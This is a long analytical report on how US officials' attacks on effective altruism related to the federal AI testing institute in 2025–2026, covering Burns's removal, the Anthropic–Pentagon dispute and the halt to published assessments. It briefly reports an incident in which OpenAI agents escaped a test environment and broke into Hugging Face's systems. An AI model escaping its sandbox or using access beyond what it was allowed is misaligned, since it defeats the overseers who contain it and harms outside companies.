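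Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard a month later, read the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. A change in Britain supports his reading. In February 2025, days after Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would stop working on bias and disinformation. British ministers too had found "security" a more useful word than "safety", though they were not fighting effective altruism. They may also have wanted to please Washington, so their decision is not fully independent evidence of a wider trend.

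### Critics who did cite effective altruism

The clearest attack on the institute over effective altruism came on 23 April 2024, a week after Christiano's appointment and more than a year before the renaming. *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), published in the conservative magazine The Federalist, accused Biden of weaponising "a previously neutral executive agency". It called Christiano a leader of effective altruism and linked the movement to Sam Bankman-Fried. There is no record of Christiano leading any of the movement's organisations. The complaint was therefore already available to Republicans who wanted to use it when they took power.

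In 2025 the most persistent critic was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* names him and Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, as key architects of the administration's AI policy. Around the time of the renaming, Barack Obama shared on social media a warning about job losses from AI. Sacks responded that it was part of an "influence operation" to bring about global regulation, organised by "Effective Altruist" billionaires, whom he accused of a long history of funding left-wing causes and "Trump hatred".

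Mowshowitz's *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode* (2025) examines a discussion from the same weeks on the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. The hosts accused Open Philanthropy, effective altruists and Anthropic of jointly planning "global AI governance", which they linked to diversity programmes and "woke" AI. One host said that "hardcore leftists" were funding the people involved. The transcript Mowshowitz used mostly doesn't identify the speakers, so it would be unfair to attribute each remark to Sacks.

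Mowshowitz writes about AI and fears that it could kill everyone, so he was not a neutral judge. But his main factual objections are easy to check. Anthropic was not asking for a pause in AI development, and its chief executive had written at length about the need to stay ahead of China. Mowshowitz also thought effective altruists were mostly indifferent to diversity programmes. The hosts had treated people who fear catastrophe and people who fear discrimination as one group, though the two had been criticising each other for years.

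Other attacks followed in the autumn:

- **Fox News, September 2025.** Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* presented effective altruism as a threat to Trump's plans for AI. Its target was Jason Matheny, the head of RAND.
- **Krishnan, October 2025.** He argued on X that the "EA" and AI safety lobby had long been allied with the left and was angry about losing influence. He accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California, which had just passed a law requiring more openness from AI companies. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported his remarks.
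- **Sacks, October 2025.** He accused Anthropic, the only leading AI company to back the California law, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means that a company bends the rules in its own favour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long rebuttal of what he called inaccurate claims about the company's policies.
- **Sacks, November 2025.** He claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI.

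For the last claim, Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps organisations concerned with AI risk. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt attributed more than $1 billion to a few donors, among them Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, and called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest. The total covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, so it includes research as well as publicity. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that the benefits of AI outweighed the harms. That gap could have many causes, including differences in government, media and jobs, and the poll cannot separate them from the effect of donations.

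An Open Philanthropy spokesperson answered that AI had enormous potential but also unprecedented risks, as leaders of both parties recognised, and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the fears that the billionaires pay to publicise. If he is right, the money can't explain much of the public's distrust.

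### The argument from officials' later jobs

Like Kelly, Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, took a job at Anthropic, and Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, became an adviser to the company. Sacks criticised these ties most bluntly in March 2026, in a post that drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship. He was replying to a video in which the investor Marc Andreessen accused Biden's staff of trying to centralise control of AI. "And guess where those Biden AI staffers went to work," Sacks wrote, naming Anthropic.

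Critics have documented some steps of the full argument well. Moskovitz funded think tanks through Open Philanthropy, which gave Georgetown's CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of CSET's funding. He was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the White House at about the same time and brought in Buchanan, a senior CSET staff member. Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged Trump to keep them. Buchanan then went to work with Anthropic, as did Kelly and Chhabra. The Washington Examiner assembled most of this sequence in April 2026 from public records and government documents.

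Another link between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic appeared when Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder (Fortune, 2025). Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

The sequence still doesn't show that these people were working for a common purpose while in government. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary while he was on loan to the White House, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy's donations to CSET did not pay for his government work. He told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that Trump had used the same law to hire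 AI experts. Limits on chip exports also had many supporters who simply feared China's military.

Kelly fits the argument least well, because she is not known to have worked at CSET, RAND or any organisation run by effective altruists before she joined the institute. She had the same employer as Buchanan under Biden and again afterwards, and that was enough for her to be counted as part of the network.

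The usual reply is that the field has few experts and few employers. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was "almost certainly simply snapping up talent that was available". He cited a Semafor report that Anthropic also had Republican-aligned policy staff, including Benjamin Merkel and Mary Croghan. People who had just written federal AI policy would interest any AI company, and a change of president had put them on the job market at the same time.

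Figures from the Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that tracks officials who move into industry, allow a rough test. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had identified 98 senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry by 3 August 2026. A newsletter nine days later, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), gave the totals for the companies the group considered most important.

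| Company | Former senior Biden officials |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 |
| Anthropic | 14 |
| Meta | 9 |
| Palantir | 3 |

If a network of effective altruists had been placing its members, Anthropic would probably have been the top destination, and a defence contractor such as Palantir would have been an odd one. About one official in seven went to Anthropic. However, the count covers every kind of senior official, from diplomats to chip-subsidy managers, and does not adjust for company size. Anthropic's share was much higher among the handful who led Biden's work on AI, the group Sacks was talking about. He was right that several of them went there, but he had no evidence that their reason for going had already guided their work in government.

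The Revolving Door Project is also unconvinced by the reply about scarce talent. It accepts that Trump's cuts may have pushed some officials out of government, but points out that well-qualified people can find jobs outside AI. It thinks companies made the hires to gain influence over the next Democratic administration. That would explain the hires at all four companies without involving effective altruism, and it is a serious objection to Kelly's move whatever she believes.

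### Weighing the explanations

Sorting the public attacks by target makes it easier to see how little of the criticism of effective altruism concerned the institute.

| Date | Critic | Main target | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The Federalist | The institute | Christiano's place in effective altruism |
| July 2024 | Cruz | Biden's AI staffing | Outside donors, including an effective altruist, paying federal staff |
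| September 2024 | Cruz | RAND and Biden's order | Links to Open Philanthropy and AI companies |
| November 2024 | Cruz | GovAI and Biden's AI policy | Foreign influence and censorship |
| Mid-2025 | Sacks | Effective altruist donors | An organised campaign for global regulation |
| September 2025 | Fox News | Matheny | Resistance to Trump's AI plans |
| October 2025 | Krishnan | AI safety groups | Alliance with the left and lobbying in California |
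| October 2025 | Sacks | Anthropic | Regulatory capture |
| November 2025 | Sacks | Open Philanthropy and other donors | Paying for public distrust of AI |
| March 2026 | Sacks | Anthropic and Biden's AI staff | Officials' later jobs |

Each event in the overhaul has a simpler explanation than effective-altruism ties. Kelly had helped write an order that Trump cancelled. The reported layoffs followed a government-wide rule on probationary employees. The administration that renamed the institute associated "safety" with regulation and with Democratic views on speech. Hostility to Biden is the most general explanation, but it doesn't explain why Trump kept the institute when he cancelled the order, since no statute prevented him from closing it. His decision to keep it suggests that his officials disliked its origins and name more than its work.

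Effective altruism may still have played a part in private. Sacks and Krishnan were shaping AI policy while Lutnick's department redesigned the institute, and they could have passed on their opinion of the movement. But in 2025 the administration took none of the obvious steps to remove the movement's influence, such as dismissing Christiano, ending the agreement with Anthropic or stopping the tests of biological risk. Krishnan also co-wrote the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which gave NIST the job of evaluating Chinese models. He evidently saw no contradiction between attacking effective altruists and giving more work to an office that employed one of the researchers most often linked to them.

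By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, was complaining that the office had too little money.

In 2025 the ties did more harm to Anthropic than to the institute. Semafor reported that the White House was angry at the company largely because it had hired Kelly, Chhabra and Buchanan and had lobbied against a ban on state AI laws. Goldman also thought such hires might have contributed to the bad relations. The institute needed Anthropic's cooperation to test the company's models, and Anthropic employed many of the people best able to run such tests. A quarrel with Anthropic was therefore likely to affect the institute once it tried to recruit from there, as it did with Collin Burns in April 2026.

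## The removal of Collin Burns as director in April 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the institute. He lost the job within days. Press reports attributed his removal to his time at Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court. That case had nothing to do with the institute, but it explains why experience that would normally count as a qualification was held against him.

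### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had supplied the American military since June 2024. By early 2026 it had spent months negotiating with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, over the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted access for every lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for exceptions for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

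Anthropic gave its reasons in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It thought today's models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, and it considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Hegseth's main objection was that Anthropic was seeking a veto over military operations, which he said were for the president and the public to control. The worry behind this is reasonable, since a commander can't base plans on a tool that its supplier might withhold. Anthropic replied that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had not affected a single government mission.

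Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to give way. Otherwise the Pentagon could label it a "supply-chain risk" and force military contractors to cut ties with it. That designation is meant for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei. Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that a senior Pentagon official called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a God-complex". Trump then announced a government-wide ban on the company's tools, and shortly after the deadline Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk.

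Hegseth brought effective altruism into the dispute in his announcement, which the EA Forum post *Department of War* reproduces in full. He wrote that Anthropic and Amodei had tried to strong-arm the military while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", and he dismissed the company's terms of service as "defective altruism". He also barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, though the Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months.

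Hegseth gave no evidence that the movement had shaped Anthropic's terms. Neither exception depends on longtermism or on a belief that AI might destroy humanity, and people with no connection to effective altruism supported both. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon, called them "commonsense policies" in his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026). One commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that Anthropic objected only to using autonomous weapons before the technology was reliable, not to the weapons in principle.

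Some effective altruists welcomed the insult. One wrote that they had never been prouder to belong to the movement. Another warned that the movement had a public relations problem with about half of the American political spectrum, including the president, and that the forum's reaction was making it worse.

Anthropic sued, arguing that the law let Hegseth restrict the use of Claude only in military contracts, not in contractors' other business. In late March Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a *Preliminary Injunction Order* that barred the agencies from enforcing the measures while the case continued. According to Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), she found that the record supported the inference that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it, which she called "classic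 illegal First Amendment retaliation". In August Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally, and Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was likely to fight the decision.

### Burns's appointment and removal, day by day

Burns had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile. Before that, he worked at OpenAI, where he led a study of whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. The institute tests both companies' models.

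Relations between the White House and Anthropic were improving when Commerce chose Burns. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities were so strong that the company gave only about 40 organisations access. On 17 April, Fortune's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that the chief of staff would discuss the model with Amodei.

Burns probably started work the following Monday, 20 April. No announcement gives the date, but Transformer reported that he was removed four days into the job, and the news broke on Thursday the 23rd. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published that day by the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that the Commerce Department had chosen Burns but then decided on Chris Fall, a science official from Trump's first administration. A department official thanked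 Burns for his willingness to serve.

The Washington Post published a different account on Friday 24 April, reporting that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Hansen, a reporter at the government technology site MeriTalk, summarised the Post's account about a week later, when NIST confirmed to him that Fall had been appointed.

| | The Washington Post, as relayed by Hansen | The Daily Signal, as reported by Mitchell |
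|---|---|---|
| Burns's position | Director | Chosen as director but still in the onboarding process |
| Who acted | The White House | The Commerce Department |
| Reason | His previous job at Anthropic | None beyond a decision to "move in a different direction" |
| Who said so | Unnamed sources | Unnamed sources and an unnamed Commerce official |

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Onboarding can continue for weeks after someone starts a job, so Burns could have been director for four days and still have been onboarding. A note at the end of Mitchell's article discloses that an earlier version said Burns "would leave CAISI", which implies that he had already joined. The change brought the article closer to the department's position that he had never quite taken over.

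The Daily Signal's account also does not rule out pressure from the White House. The department could have "selected a different person" because the White House told it to. If the president's staff had just overruled its choice, the department would have good reason to describe the change as its own.

The weakest part of the Post's account is that the White House only "realized" where Burns had worked. His employer was on his public profile, so Commerce would have had to miss or ignore it. More likely, Commerce knew and either did not consult the White House or did not foresee its reaction. If so, the department recruited him for his expertise, and the White House objected because he had worked for a company it was fighting.

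Later reports add little independent support. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* stated as fact, without giving a source, that the administration had pushed Burns out over his ties to Anthropic. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* attributed the explanation to reports at the time, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* credited the Post. Transformer was more cautious, writing that the move "was attributed in part" to antipathy toward Anthropic. The administration has never publicly confirmed the explanation, but it is still the only specific one available, and it fits the timing.

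### Whether anyone cited effective altruism against Burns

None of these accounts quotes or describes anyone citing effective altruism against Burns. Of the four kinds of tie, they document only employment, through his job at Anthropic. The evidence therefore supports the claim that there was an objection to his former employer, but not the claim that the White House removed him for being an effective altruist.

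The distinction may mean little, because Hegseth had spent February treating Anthropic and effective altruism as the same thing. An official who shared that view might have rejected Burns over Anthropic while objecting to effective altruism, though two comparisons count against this.

One comparison is with Paul Christiano, who had a much longer public association with effective altruism. Critics had attacked him for it by name, yet he kept his post at the institute when Burns lost his. Officials who wanted to clear out the movement would have had an easier target in Christiano. He had given up his seat on Anthropic's trust two years earlier and had never been an employee there, so an objection to recent Anthropic staff would have applied to Burns but not to him. The comparison isn't perfect, because a director is more prominent than a researcher.

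Burns had also worked at OpenAI, which employed many people worried about catastrophe too, but no report suggests that anyone at the White House minded. An ordinary concern about conflicts of interest would have applied to both companies, although his job at Anthropic was more recent. Anthropic differed from OpenAI in its quarrel with the administration.

David Sacks, who had spent months attacking Anthropic and effective altruists, gave up his White House post in March, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. He remained an outside adviser and could have objected to Burns privately, but there are no reports that he did.

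### Objections to the removal

The argument against removing Burns is that the institute lost a rare expert over a dispute he had no part in. He did not negotiate Anthropic's contract, and a judge had found a month earlier that the government was probably retaliating against the company illegally. Transformer called him "highly respected". Transformer's main funder, the successor to Open Philanthropy, has an interest in AI safety researchers getting such jobs, but the argument about his expertise does not rely on that description.

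The administration could have made a better case than it did. The director oversees tests of Anthropic's models, and Burns had come almost straight from the company. Rivals could say he was favouring his old colleagues if he gave Claude a good report, but if he recused himself, the institute's head could not help judge one of the most important developers. That was a sound argument for limiting his role or choosing someone else at the start, but it was just as sound in March, before Commerce picked him, and the department did not offer it when it replaced him.

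The White House's behaviour also makes it hard to see the removal as part of a consistent policy towards Anthropic. Mitchell noted a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's blacklist. A week after Burns left, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) described the White House as moving towards readmitting the company because its models were too powerful to ignore. Officials were willing to use Anthropic's technology and negotiate with its chief executive but, on the Post's account, would not let its former employee run a small testing office.

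The most formal objection came nearly four months later, on 13 August, when Representative Ro Khanna of California wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that the department had "ousted" Burns after four days and that many people believed the reason was hostility to Burns's former employer (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for the "specific justifications" by 1 September.

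Most of Khanna's letter was about China. He complained that the institute had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and argued that it needed a permanent leader because those models might be only three to six months behind American ones. Burns's removal was his first example of an unstable office. Khanna did not mention effective altruism.

His evidence on Burns was second-hand, since the footnote cites the Post and the technology site PCMag. He was also careless about Fall. He wrote early in the letter that Fall had resigned, but in his list of questions that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men. Public reporting supports that description much better for Burns than for Fall.

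### Chris Fall's three months as director

Fall had spent almost his entire career in government science. Trained in neuroscience and mechanical engineering, he had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He then spent more than three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that he was advising the deputy commerce secretary when he took over the institute. The department could therefore replace Burns within days with someone it already employed, who had served Trump before and had never worked at an AI company.

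A Commerce Department spokesperson said Fall had the "scientific leadership" needed to evaluate the most advanced models. His experience suited him to running a research agency, but he had much less direct experience than Burns in building and testing language models and could rely on the institute's staff for that work.

Anthropic dominated Fall's term anyway. On 12 June, acting on Trump's instructions, Lutnick phoned Amodei to say that Anthropic would receive a letter imposing export controls on its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government was worried about the models' hacking abilities. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called back that night after realising he would have to take the models offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and Fall led technical talks with the company on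 restoring access.

The institute tested the models' safeguards during this period. According to Mitchell, Anthropic announced that the institute's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". But the administration had stopped the institute from publishing its assessments that same month, so the public had only Anthropic's account of the researchers' views. Lutnick lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, saying that Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

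These weeks are the best argument for the administration's choice. Burns would have understood the safeguards better than Fall, but he would have been judging his former colleagues' work in a dispute worth a lot of money to them, so many people would have discounted a favourable verdict from him. Fall had no such conflict of interest, though this does not seem to have given the institute much influence. Transformer reported that the institute's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest among senior officials, business leaders and others close to the president. In July the White House also left the institute out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for federal agencies to share reports of software flaws, even though the Commerce Department took part.

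Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios without giving a reason. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman became acting director. Nothing in the reports connects Fall's departure with effective altruism or with ties to an AI company.

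The official's remark also weakens the department's account of Burns's removal in April. If Commerce had dropped Burns because it had found a better permanent director in Fall, it would not have appointed Fall temporarily. A temporary appointment makes more sense if the department had to fill a sudden vacancy, as the Post's account implies. But the official may have made up the temporary arrangement in July to make a resignation look planned. Fall had been publicly introduced as "the next Director", without the word "acting" or "interim".

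### The effect on recruiting experts

The removal plausibly hurt recruiting, though this is undocumented. The institute has to recruit largely from a few AI companies, and researchers who leave them for the government usually take a large pay cut. After April, Anthropic employees also had reason to think that the White House might withdraw a job offer, or the job itself, because of a quarrel between Anthropic and the government. People at other companies could not be sure that their own employer would stay in favour.

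No report identifies a candidate who turned the institute down for this reason. Transformer suggested that a law making the institute permanent would give it stability that "might help it attract more talent", but described no failed recruitment. Commerce said in July that it expected to name a director within weeks, but the institute still had no permanent head in November, according to ABC News. Good candidates may have been wary, or the administration may not have decided what it wanted the office to do.

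## Attacks on effective altruism in autumn 2026 and the institute's position

In 2025 a few White House advisers attacked effective altruism, mostly on social media and podcasts. In September 2026 the Pentagon began attacking it too. By then the institute had no permanent director and could no longer publish most of its findings, but the dates and the reported reasons mostly point to causes other than the campaign against effective altruism.

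### Coxon's resignation and the Pentagon's post

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a public attack on the AI companies, and Christiano published his own warning the next day. Within days Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026).

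Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that on 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "The robots will not be taking over" and that "The whole thing is a hoax". In his posts, Trump compared people who warn about AI with people who warn about climate change. He also predicted that the public would soon find out who the people warning about AI were working for, but he did not say who it was.

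By 15 September the Pentagon had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, again used his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" for groups with links to the movement.

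The new official statements came from a small group, although Forlini described a chorus of Trump officials. The post appeared on the account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer, a job Michael also holds. Forlini also quoted Hegseth's words about "sanctimonious rhetoric", but they date from his February announcement against Anthropic. Trump did not name effective altruism in the remarks that Scribner and Mother Jones quoted.

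Officials were probably responding to the calls for a slower pace rather than to Coxon's resignation, which started the week of warnings. Scribner linked the attacks to those calls, and a request from the heads of the largest AI companies threatened the administration's policy far more than one researcher's departure did. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a commentary hostile to both sides, called the Pentagon's post "seemingly unprompted". None of the officials' quoted remarks mention Coxon, the institute or Christiano, who was still advising it.

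The administration mainly argued that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States. Forlini reported that officials also feared for the stock market, which AI companies had pushed up. People can weigh both arguments without knowing whether anyone is an effective altruist, and calling the other side's view an ideology lets officials avoid answering it.

### The claims about a funding network

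Around the same time, the New York Post warned that some of those calling for a slowdown, including Amodei, had ties to effective altruism. On 29 October the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, ran a more detailed version by Wang (2026). *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Wang thought they had exploited three events: Coxon's resignation, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

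Wang's case centres on the letter of 28 July, in which 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. The organisers acknowledged support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Wang linked Encode to effective altruism through the donors it lists publicly, and Guidelight through the careers and political donations of its leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler.

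Two of his claims about Hedley concern grants. One is that Hedley used to be a director of Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. Wang's evidence for the sum is an archived copy of the fund's website, which can show what the fund promised but not how much it had paid when FTX collapsed in November 2022 or how much, if any, Longview later returned. The dates are a bigger problem for Wang, because Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, more than a year after the collapse. Wang also did not claim that Longview had paid for Guidelight or the letter.

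The other claim is that Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. This claim is stronger because the connection is current and Wang's source is the forecasting institute's own funding page. But it concerns the funding of a different organisation that Hedley also works with, and neither grant shows who paid for the letter, even if Wang's figures are all right.

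Wang had better evidence that Hedley belongs to the movement. He has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 and spoke at an Effective Altruism Global conference in 2016, so it is fair to say that at least one effective altruist helped organise the letter. Wang's evidence about Adler is much weaker. Wang noted that Adler had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and called its founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist", but cited no source for the label. That institute promotes technological progress, so working there is an unlikely background for someone campaigning to slow it down. Adler also gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funds from a group financed mainly by Anthropic, which shows that he shared a political aim with the company.

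To show that the events were "premeditated", Wang would need evidence from before they happened, such as a draft or a message. Links between people show only that they knew one another. His own dates suggest a quick reaction, since the letter came out a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face jointly disclosed the incident. The 1,300 signatories worked at the companies they wanted the government to slow down, and their reasons for signing can't be inferred from who helped organise the letter. Coxon is also hard to fit into Wang's account, because he accused the AI companies that Wang treated as part of the network.

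Links this loose would also tie the Stanford Review to effective altruism. Peter Thiel co-founded it as a student, and The New Republic listed him among the billionaires who have publicly embraced and funded parts of the movement.

Those accused have replied more to the general charge than to Wang's particular claims. Scribner noted that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, though *Time* found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Open Philanthropy had already described its work as nonpartisan when Sacks made a similar accusation in 2025. That description does not answer the complaint about co-ordination, but the letter's organisers had already disclosed the help they received.

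### The halt to published assessments

The institute lost most of its public voice three months before the Pentagon's post. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that directed the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

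A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. Hindustan Times reprinted the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Journal's sources said the order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted testing to give more weight to security. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing.

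The same people said the notice of the newer testing agreements had vanished from the Commerce Department's website in May because White House officials had asked the institute to remove it until the order was finished. They also said that some officials thought Burns's removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. This adds another newspaper's sources to the Washington Post's, though the two papers may have spoken to the same people.

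The article described a struggle over who would control model testing, and nobody in it mentioned effective altruism. Sacks, the movement's most persistent critic, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models. OpenAI told officials that the institute was important and should keep its power.

The halt also affected work that effective altruists had no special interest in, including the findings on Communist Party propaganda in Chinese models that Khanna (2026) asked about in his August letter. Officials who wanted to remove the movement's influence had no reason to suppress those findings.

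The halt was partial. In July NIST published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of a new Chinese model. Khanna quoted its finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In the autumn NIST listed new guidance from the institute on preparing for and responding to incidents in training and evaluation. OpenAI's agents had broken out during an evaluation, so with this guidance the institute was still working on a problem close to the one Christiano and Coxon had warned about.

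Republicans objected to the halt too. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). He supported a role for the NSA but asked both men to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He praised its staff as a trusted resource for American AI companies, cited its reports on DeepSeek as an example of useful public work, and did not mention effective altruism.

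### The new name and the White House reporting line

The institute's second renaming had little to do with the institute itself. In September Trump decided that "artificial intelligence" was an inadequate name. He asked his followers to choose between "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence, then settled on "super intelligence". Federal agencies adopted the term. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's general page on AI, last changed on 30 September 2026. The National Science Foundation has a similar page, *Super Intelligence*. The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the same weeks.

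"Superintelligence" would be a strange word to use in an attack on effective altruism. People in and around the movement have long used it for the kind of system they fear most, while Trump uses it as praise.

On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two unnamed former officials who said the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting could mean anything from a weekly phone call to approval of every test result. The article did not identify the office or say who had made the request. The Associated Press granted the two former officials anonymity to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

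Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy. Neither the Associated Press nor anyone it quoted mentioned effective altruism.

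The September attacks could affect the institute through the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to co-ordinate the government's work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would head it and that Michael would be among its other leaders. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff and handles the government's dealings with AI companies. Michael, who had just called effective altruism dystopian, therefore gained influence over policy in the institute's field. But no report has placed the institute under the force or described Michael interfering with the institute. If the unnamed office is Kratsios's, the institute may be reporting to someone who has asked for it to have more money.

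It is also unclear who speaks for the institute. The acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs NIST. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Transformer wrote that the institute would reportedly play a "crucial" part in the White House's voluntary standards for AI models. The White House finished a framework for testing such models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. At the end of that month, AI companies promised Trump they would work with independent auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role that left for government testing.

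The table separates the events that critics tied to effective altruism from those that had other explanations.

| Event in 2026 | Reason given or reported | Who tied it to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of testing agreements removed, May | An executive order was still being drafted | Nobody on record |
| Halt to most published assessments, June | Carrying out the order; a struggle over who controls testing | Nobody on record |
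| No permanent director since July | A search for candidates | Nobody on record |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | Signatories' concern about automated AI development | Wang |
| Coxon's resignation, September | His fears about AI | Wang |
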